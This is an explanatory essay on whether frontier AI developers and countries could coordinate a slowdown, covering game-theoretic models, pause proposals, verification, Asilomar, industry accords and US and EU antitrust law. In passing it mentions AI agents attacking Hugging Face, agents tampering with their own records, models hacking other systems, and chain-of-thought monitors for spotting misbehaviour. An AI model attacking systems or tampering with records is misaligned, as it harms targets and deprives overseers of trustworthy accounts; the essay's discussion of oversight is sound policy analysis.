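Both companies would rather slow down together, for 4 points each, than race each other, for 2 each. But A does better by racing whatever B does. It scores 5 instead of 4 if B slows, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't solve it, because A would gain by racing even if it fully trusted B to slow down.

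Now suppose the developers care less about winning a reckless race, so that racing while the other slows scores 3 instead of 5. If A expects B to slow, A now does best by slowing too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both developers may still race, because one that slows alone scores 0. With these numbers, A should slow only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to slow.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that countries racing to build superintelligence are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. If a superintelligence could defeat every army, losing control of it would ruin the country that built it as well as the country that lost the race. The same could be true of companies, but a company can make a lot of money from a lead long before anything goes wrong, so some may be in a prisoner's dilemma instead.

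Verification, penalties and conditional promises can all help. The table shows one developer's scores under each.

| Arrangement | Both slow | It races, rival slows | It slows, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with inspectors who catch three cheats in four | 4 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a penalty of 3 for racing | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
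| Prisoner's dilemma, with binding conditional promises | 4 | Impossible | Impossible | 2 |

When inspectors catch a cheat in this example, they do so early enough for the rival to resume racing, which leaves both with 2. Cheating is then worth 2.75 on average, so it no longer beats slowing down together. Slowing down is also less risky, and a developer needs to see only about a 29% chance that its rival will cooperate for slowing to be worthwhile. Inspections would not be enough if they caught fewer than one cheat in three.

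A penalty of 3 makes slowing the better choice even when the rival races, so the companies don't have to trust each other. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that supervisors inside banks have an effect only because the government can punish the banks severely. METR, by contrast, can embarrass Anthropic but has no power to fine the company.

In a conditional promise, each developer commits to slow down for as long as the other does. If the promises are binding, neither can end up racing alone, and both prefer slowing together (4 each) to racing together (2 each). In practice, a developer can't respond to cheating it hasn't noticed, and it can't take back a rival's six-month head start, so conditional promises need good verification too.

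### Four designs

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023 asking every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio. No leading developer paused. The letter asked for a pause that the public could verify, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. But it did not say who would verify the pause or how to tell whether an unfinished model would be more powerful than GPT-4. Laboratories were meant to use the time to write shared safety rules, though they could have resumed training after six months without any.

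Later that year Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing", in which developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the related work and notify the others, who would pause similar work. They would all resume once they had studied the problem and met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to hold developers to this: public pressure, a contract, a single auditor that all the developers hire, and a law.

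Under such a scheme, Anthropic and Google might have had to stop work on similar agents after July's attack on Hugging Face, until someone had shown how to contain them. But a developer that finds a danger would have to stop its own work, so it has a reason not to look very hard. For that reason, a shared auditor or a law is a better choice than public pressure.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, embedded evaluators would check what each company is doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in this order, and that some will be much harder than others.

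He thinks regulation is the best way to pace American companies because it also binds unwilling companies. But laws take time, so he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of his proposals for China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modeled on SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles.

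OpenAI's proposal uses a measure called perplexity. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the logarithm, and reverse the sign. They then average the results over a long text the model has not seen. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Lower is better. (Perplexity itself is the number *e* raised to this score.)

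In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki gives the company's scores on its own code. The last column converts each score into the typical probability a model with that score gives to the right token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
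| Where Pachocki expects the next major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

The steps look small, but Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.68. So he wants developers to agree not to go beyond a set score until their ability to monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. One such milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

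A company can measure perplexity throughout pretraining, so it could stop before reaching a limit. Unlike a cap on computing power, a limit on perplexity would not loosen as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result each year, then after two years a developer that obeyed a cap of 10²⁷ operations could train a model that would once have needed four times as many.

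But perplexity misses much of what makes today's models capable. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and could do far more. Most of the improvement came from later stages of training, which taught the models to reason. A company could keep improving its models that way while staying within the limit, which is presumably why Pachocki wants to use other measurements as well.

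Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company tests its models on its own text and divides text into tokens differently. An outside evaluator could avoid much of this by running every model on the same secret text and averaging the scores per character. The larger problem is that OpenAI's Pachocki proposed no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he also didn't specify the milestone or who would verify it.

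| Design | What triggers restraint | Who checks | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Nobody named | After at least six months |
| Coordinated pausing | A model fails a test for dangerous abilities | The developers, a shared auditor or a regulator | When developers meet safety thresholds |
| Amodei's three steps | Capabilities grow faster than safeguards | Embedded evaluators, then governments | No end date; each advance waits for its safeguards |
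| OpenAI's thresholds | A model reaches an agreed perplexity score | Nobody named | When monitoring reaches a milestone |

Amodei best answers the question of who checks, and OpenAI offers the most measurable trigger. The two proposals would work better together, with METR or a similar organization confirming each company's score. But the companies are still far from agreeing on this. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Musk did not endorse any particular policy when he said "Dario is right."

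### "Go ahead"

On 13 September, David Sacks told Amodei and Altman that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (quoted in full in Townhall, 2026). He calls the two companies a duopoly and says they face enormous lawsuits if their models cause a serious cyberattack, and that making their models more predictable would please customers. He adds that demanding regulation first would look like blackmail, and that if they don't slow down, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

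The last inference is wrong because a developer that slows alone gets the worst score in both of the games above, so a sincere company might also refuse to. But Sacks has a good point if the leaders are far enough ahead to slow down without losing the lead.

The companies have only short leads over each other. In the spring, Anthropic was perhaps four months ahead of OpenAI at exploiting software flaws, according to Epoch AI's index, and that is only one skill. Google is close as well, so Anthropic would probably fall behind if it alone stopped for six months. Sacks says Anthropic and OpenAI should agree not to build superintelligence. That would help, but competition law may restrict such an agreement between competitors.

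Their lead over Chinese developers is longer, but probably not long enough. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. A company with a three-month lead would lose it by stopping for three months or working at half speed for six.

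So the leaders could have taken Sacks's advice for a few months without losing the lead, and Anthropic's six-week delay was well within that limit. But they would lose the lead if they took the extra year or two that Amodei wants, unless their rivals slowed down too.

The true lead may be longer than three months, because OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models that they haven't released. Their rivals also learn from them, partly by distillation (training one model on another's answers), and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. In his reply to Amodei's November essay, thezvi says America's lead is larger than Amodei thinks and doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself. Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. But Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can really measure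 the frontier, so all these estimates may be far off.

### Would China slow down?

Roussel and colleagues used game theory to ask when two rival countries would pause work on superintelligence. In their model, a country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both. They score a safe win as 1 and allow the harm from a catastrophe to be much larger. Their formulas give the following results for two equally capable countries, if the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology.

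| How bad the catastrophe is, compared with the value of winning | What the two countries do |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause |
| More than about 8.9 times | Both pause, even without trust |

Human extinction is presumably more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But leaders who doubt that superintelligence would be dangerous will act as if the harm were small.

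The results change if one country has a lead slightly larger than the other could gain by skipping precautions. The leader will pause, whatever its rival does, once the catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The country that is behind will pause only if the catastrophe is more than about 3.6 times as bad. Between those figures, the leader pauses and its rival races to catch up.

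This is a problem for Amodei, who wants the United States to slow down and to keep advanced chips from China. In the model, a larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and its rival less willing. Chip controls could therefore give American companies more time but make a deal with Beijing harder to reach. The New Indian Express notes that Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with China.

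Talk of total victory also makes a deal harder. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If two equal countries trusted each other but expected the winner to take everything, they would pause only once the catastrophe was 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If they expected the loser to get 30% of what the winner gets, they would pause at 0.8 times.

The model leaves out a lot, such as repeated decisions and any disagreement between the two countries about how bad a catastrophe would be. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter. Still, their results contradict the common claim that a country's self-interest always requires it to race.

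China's response has been mixed. Its state media attacked Amodei's essay but also called for cooperation. In September the White House said it was setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline gives the two governments some practice at hearing bad news from each other before they try to agree on anything harder, though it doesn't slow AI development.

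### What a slowdown could miss

A developer or a country could agree to slow down and then train a model in secret. Katzke and Futerman think the training would be hard to hide, because a large project uses enormous amounts of electricity and needs buildings, supply chains and many researchers. Secret projects can also leak, as when spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

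But you can't tell from outside what a data centre is doing. The New Indian Express observes that one where an AI is training its successor looks exactly like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Missiles were easier to limit because satellites could count them. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which they couldn't. A first agreement on AI might also cover only what inspectors can check, such as the size of data centres. Enforcing limits on how fast AI improves itself would require people or monitoring equipment inside the data centres.

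Research on algorithms is even harder to police, because much of it needs only small experiments. If a pause stopped large training runs but let this research continue, developers would save up their discoveries and use them all at once when the pause ended. The resulting jump in capabilities could be more dangerous than steady progress. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rapid surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which would make the jump larger than it would have been when the Future of Life Institute wrote its letter. Developers could reduce the jump by resuming in stages. Amodei's proposed wait before a company uses a new model in its own research would also help, because it would slow the work that produces these discoveries.

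An agreement to slow down would not affect models that people have already downloaded. Unless it also covered open-weight developers, they would keep improving their models and could catch up with the companies that had slowed down. If open models are only three to seven months behind, a year's slowdown at the frontier could let anyone download a model about as dangerous as the leaders' best. The slowdown would still delay more dangerous models, at least until an open-weight developer moved ahead.

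### Asilomar

Scientists have slowed down together before. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, in which scientists join DNA from different organisms. They worried most about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and about putting genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria that might infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

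The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists and others met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments and to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the danger of each experiment. For example, some work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

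It helped that the list of banned experiments was short, few laboratories could do them, and the scientists knew one another and roughly when the pause would end. Hardly anyone was making money from gene splicing yet, and a researcher who broke the later rules could lose their funding, a penalty that changes the scores in the table. The feared epidemics never came, and the government relaxed the rules within a few years.

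AI also has few leading developers, and many of their researchers know one another. But a pause could cost AI companies billions of dollars in sales, while Berg's colleagues lost little more than time and the chance to publish first. A better comparison would be a hypothetical moratorium in 1985, when biotechnology companies already had shareholders and products.

Asilomar is less encouraging about rival countries. Soviet scientists attended the conference, but the Soviet Union was then secretly building up a weapons programme, and Western scientists had no way of knowing. The programme later engineered germs to resist antibiotics.

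### What the companies have signed

On 29 September six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Google's Sundar Pichai. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company promised to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and stop them from hacking other systems
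- give an internal team the job of checking those controls
- hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check them too
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement sets up no common auditor or testing method. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had until the end of the month to form their internal teams and hire auditors, and that minimum standards were due by the end of January.

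The accord doesn't require anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still make a slowdown easier, because companies can check one another's promises more easily if they have outside auditors. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity as part of the work on standards.

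In November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reports that the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Alaga and Schuett's scheme also includes shared alerts, but the companies have not agreed to pause when they receive one.

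### Those who want a halt, and those who want no slowdown

Some people think pacing is far too weak. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. The institute's polling found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable.

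A ban is simpler than pacing in one way, because inspectors would not have to decide how fast is too fast, but they would still need to define superintelligence and notice when a developer was getting close to it. A lasting ban would need to cover every country able to build superintelligence, and it would prevent whatever good a safe superintelligence could have done.

Opponents of any slowdown say it would throw away those benefits and let China win. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute wrote after the 2025 statement that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that China would also have to keep, unless China would cheat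 and get away with it. The American Conservative objects even to a slowdown among American companies, arguing that it would create a cartel that protected Anthropic.

Amodei objects to a pause partly because he fears authoritarian countries, but also because he believes AI can be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, better verification could bring him much closer to the campaigners for a halt. Otherwise, they disagree about how dangerous AI is, which verification can't resolve.

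## Would an agreement to slow down be an illegal cartel?

Companies that agreed to slow down together might still be taken to court, even if they could verify that each was complying. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition among themselves, and American law forbids many such agreements even when there are good reasons for them. Felstead (2026) raised the problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after an Anthropic essay suggested a coordinated, verified pause. In September Amodei proposed that companies coordinate, and six days later four customers sued.

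### Why the law distrusts these agreements

Suppose two developers each spend $20 billion a year improving their models, mainly to avoid losing customers to each other. If they agree to halve that spending, neither loses customers and each saves $10 billion a year. Their customers pay the same price for slower improvement. The companies would save this money even if AI posed no danger, so their wanting such an agreement is poor evidence that the danger is real.

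Two AI companies that want to slow down face the same prisoner's dilemma as two companies that want to fix prices. Competition law deliberately keeps rivals in that dilemma, because customers usually benefit when rivals can't trust one another. If AI is as dangerous as Amodei thinks, that reasoning fails, because racing to build it would hurt customers too.

The main American law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids any "contract, combination... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so Anthropic can choose on its own to delay a model for as long as it likes, but it takes a legal risk if it delays because Google has promised to do the same.

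Courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal per se, or in themselves. Once a plaintiff proves that competitors made such an agreement, the court won't consider whether it did any good. The executives responsible can also go to prison.

Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which compares the harm to competition with the benefits. The plaintiff must first show harm in a particular market. The companies can then point to a benefit, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it. Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, found in 2009 that courts had dismissed 97% of rule-of-reason cases at the first step over the previous decade. The law firm Holland & Knight therefore thinks that the choice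 between the two approaches would decide most cases about AI slowdowns.

A restriction that would otherwise be illegal may be lawful if it is ancillary, meaning a subordinate and reasonably necessary part of a legitimate joint project. Someone who sells a bakery can promise not to open another across the street for two years, because nobody would pay much for the bakery without that promise. Two existing bakers who promise only to stay off each other's streets can't use this defense, because their promise isn't part of a legitimate joint project.

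Good motives would do very little to protect such an agreement. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that companies can't defend an agreement by assuming that competition itself is unreasonable. Otherwise, almost any cartel could defend itself by claiming some public benefit. The ruling leaves it to Congress to decide when people would be better off with less competition.

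### Three possible deals

Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to share their methods for testing whether agents tamper with their own records. Each company could still build and sell whatever it liked, so a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and allow the agreement. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests using that policy as a model for AI.

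The risk is that the companies might also share other information that helps them compete. Test results from an unfinished model, for example, would show competitors how good it is and perhaps when to expect it. The venture capital firm a16z, which helped fund Leading the Future, wants the government to keep treating exchanges of innovation plans as "highly suspect" (a16z, 2026). The companies could avoid most of this risk by sending their results to METR or another outside organization, which would tell each company only how its own model had done.

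Next, suppose the companies agreed on a common safety threshold. If a test showed that a model could help someone make biological weapons, the company that built it would not release it until it had added filters. This would limit what the companies could sell, but a court would probably still apply the rule of reason, because many industries set safety standards and customers usually benefit from them. The result would depend on who wrote the threshold and whether other companies could meet it. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a threshold also influences when its competitors can release their models.

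Makers of steel electrical conduit abused a safety standard in this way in 1980. Plastic conduit was about to gain approval under the main American electrical code, so the steel interests recruited about 230 people to vote against it at the annual meeting of the association that writes the code. Attendees rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded a plastic conduit manufacturer $3.8 million, which the law requires to be tripled, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand in 1988. AI developers would be legally safer if independent experts wrote their threshold and any company could choose how to pass the test.

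A cap on the speed of progress would be much riskier legally. If the companies agreed that none would improve its best model by more than a set amount each year, a court could treat that as a limit on output and find it illegal per se. The companies could answer that courts reserve the per se rule for familiar kinds of agreement and that this one is new. But they might also lose under the rule of reason. Courts mainly weigh effects on competition, so preventing a catastrophe would be hard to claim as a benefit, and the argument closely resembles the one the engineers lost.

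A court is more likely to allow a short, specific pause. If AI agents from several companies attacked the same target, the companies could investigate together and stop similar training until they understood the cause. A court might accept that pause as ancillary to the investigation, provided it ended when the investigation did.

### The carmakers' clean-diesel cartel

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for limiting competition in emissions technology. Diesel cars can carry a liquid called AdBlue, which turns harmful nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. Between 2009 and 2014, Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured one another that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler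 escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel.

The decision against the three companies was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development. The companies had not fixed prices or divided customers, so AI companies can't assume they are safe just because they never discuss prices.

The carmakers agreed to do less for public health, whereas AI companies would say they were agreeing to do more for public safety. This difference is real, and it suggests that a safety agreement should set a minimum that any company can exceed. If the AI companies agreed that none of them needed to do more than pass a certain test, they would be repeating the carmakers' offence.

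The Commission also told the carmakers that they could standardise the opening for refilling the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid, and develop dosing software together. Sharing methods for testing AI models looks a lot like these kinds of cooperation.

The Justice Department made a similar accusation in 1969, when it sued the four largest American carmakers. It alleged that their agreement to work together on smog had become an agreement to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled without a trial.

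### Buist v. Anthropic

The four customers sued in a federal court in California on 18 September. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok (SpaceXAI's chatbot) and want to represent subscribers nationwide. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

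The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's Chris Lehane that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they date the coordination to July, when the AI companies' staff published their letter.

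Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a waiver for some safety conversations, and the plaintiffs say this shows he knew the legal risk. They also say Altman showed intent when he wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. But Altman had just promised to admit outside evaluators, which any company can lawfully do by itself, so he may have been referring only to that.

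Competitors can form an illegal agreement in public. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its only rival how they could end a price war. But he had described specific prices and customers, while Musk's "Dario is right" doesn't commit SpaceXAI to anything. Several of the companies also released better models in November.

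The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost money. Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown made a $20 subscription worth $1 less a month to 10 million people. Together they would lose $120 million a year, which a court would triple to $360 million, and any one of the companies could be liable for all of it. Nobody knows how good Claude would have been without the alleged agreement, but a company's lawyers might well advise it to avoid even a small chance of losing such a case.

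The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies invented the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an exemption from competition law. So a win for the plaintiffs would not discredit Amodei's warnings.

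SpaceXAI has tried to leave the case and take its part to private arbitration, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the judge refused to let it separate from the other companies. The judge did not decide whether the companies had agreed to anything.

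### The request for an exemption

Anthropic wanted clearer rules well before September. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the company asking regulators for guidance on what safety coordination existing law allows. Amodei's "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" went further, but it might not cover an agreement on speed. Companies can already discuss a great deal, and they need permission mostly for such an agreement.

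AI companies have since gone further and approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had already tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

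FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new competitors. He added that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has an interest too, because Cohere competes with those companies.

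Ferguson is right to worry about combining an antitrust exemption with regulation. A cartel usually struggles if outsiders can undercut it. An exemption alone would let Anthropic and OpenAI slow down together, but customers could leave for Meta or an open-weight model. Regulation alone might keep some outsiders away, but the two companies would still have to compete with each other. With both, they could face less competition from each other and from outsiders.

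The American Conservative accepts that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions but thinks the result would be a cartel anyway. Outside inspectors are less reassuring than they seem, because a cartel also needs someone to catch members who cheat. But none of the five principles in Amodei's November outline is an antitrust exemption. A company that mainly wanted a cartel would probably have included one, although it might have left it out because the earlier request was badly received.

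Competition officials from both parties doubt that the companies need an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, says existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, says any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under Biden, argues that competition law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work, and that companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe.

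Kanter's point is convincing for faults in a single product. But it doesn't address the race between companies, where one that takes an extra year on its own may lose its place to a less careful rival. He and Amodei can both be right, because most safety work needs no antitrust exemption, while the most ambitious kind of slowdown probably does.

### Legal ways to coordinate

| Route | Sharing tests | Common threshold | Cap on speed | Protection from customers' lawsuits |
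|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the agencies | Yes | Probably | Unlikely | None, though it may influence courts |
| A Justice Department review letter | Yes | If the plan is specific | Unlikely | None, though it may influence courts |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Yes | Partly | No | No triple damages |
| Government-approved voluntary agreement | Yes | Yes | Possibly | A legal defence |
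| Narrow safe harbour passed by Congress | Yes | If the law covers it | If the law covers it | As much as Congress chooses |
| Binding safety law | No agreement needed | No agreement needed | No agreement needed | Strong, if companies only obey the law |

The agencies could start by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. They asked for suggestions in February 2026 but, according to aicentral, still hadn't issued new guidelines after the comment period closed. The International Center for Law & Economics recommends protecting groups with a combined market share below 20%, or 25% for joint research. This would help startups, but the leading AI developers together would probably be far above either limit. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) instead wants a safe harbour that would let companies cooperate on AI safety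 and cybersecurity without risking prosecution.

A review letter applies to one particular plan. The companies describe what they want to do, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to sue. A letter would suit a shared set of tests, or an agreement to warn one another about attacks. But neither guidelines nor letters bind private plaintiffs, so neither would have prevented the Buist lawsuit.

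The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research somewhat more protection. Courts must judge a covered project by the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the government within 90 days, a plaintiff who wins recovers only actual losses. In the subscription example, that would cut the damages from $360 million to $120 million. The act can cover joint testing, but it generally excludes agreements that restrict what partners do in their other research, such as a cap on speed. Holland & Knight also calls the act's protection partial.

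Companies could also meet under government supervision. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request a ruse but still proposes a way to structure safety talks. An official's approval does not by itself make an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices, although federal officials had known about the scheme and encouraged it. The companies that signed September's White House accord should not assume that it lets them agree on the pace of development.

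The Defense Production Act lets the government authorise some agreements. The president must find a threat to national defence, which can include threats to critical infrastructure, and the attorney general must find that no less restrictive agreement would work. Officials attend the meetings, and companies that follow the agreement get a defence if anyone sues. The Trump administration used this process in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It could cover a temporary AI slowdown, but only if the president thought the danger was real, and Trump has called it a hoax.

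Congress could create a safe harbour without waiting for a president to agree. Lawfare suggests copying the exemption that Congress passed in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. That exemption did not cover discussions of prices or future competitive plans. A similar law for AI could cover test methods, incident reports and minimum safeguards without letting companies divide up customers or agree on release dates.

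The conditions would need enforcing. In 1994 Congress let American universities agree on how to assess students' financial need, as long as they ignored that need in admissions. Students later sued 17 leading universities, saying that some had favoured wealthy applicants, and 12 of the universities settled for a total of about $320 million without admitting wrongdoing.

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its only comparable safe harbour for standards agreed by competitors covers sustainability. Companies there must judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, and pay the fine if they are wrong.

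A binding law is the best way to cap the speed of AI development. A company that obeys a law is not making an agreement with its competitors, and officials rather than executives set the limit. Competitors are also allowed to lobby together for such a law, even if it would reduce competition.

Cigarette makers did something similar. In 1969 they offered to stop advertising on television and radio, and asked Congress for an antitrust exemption so they could do it together. Congress instead banned the advertisements from January 1971. The companies saved a lot of money, and broadcasters stopped showing most of the anti-smoking messages they had been required to run alongside the advertisements. Americans smoked slightly more for the next couple of years. A limit on the pace of AI development could likewise save developers money without making anyone safer, unless it also required them to use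 the extra time for safety work.
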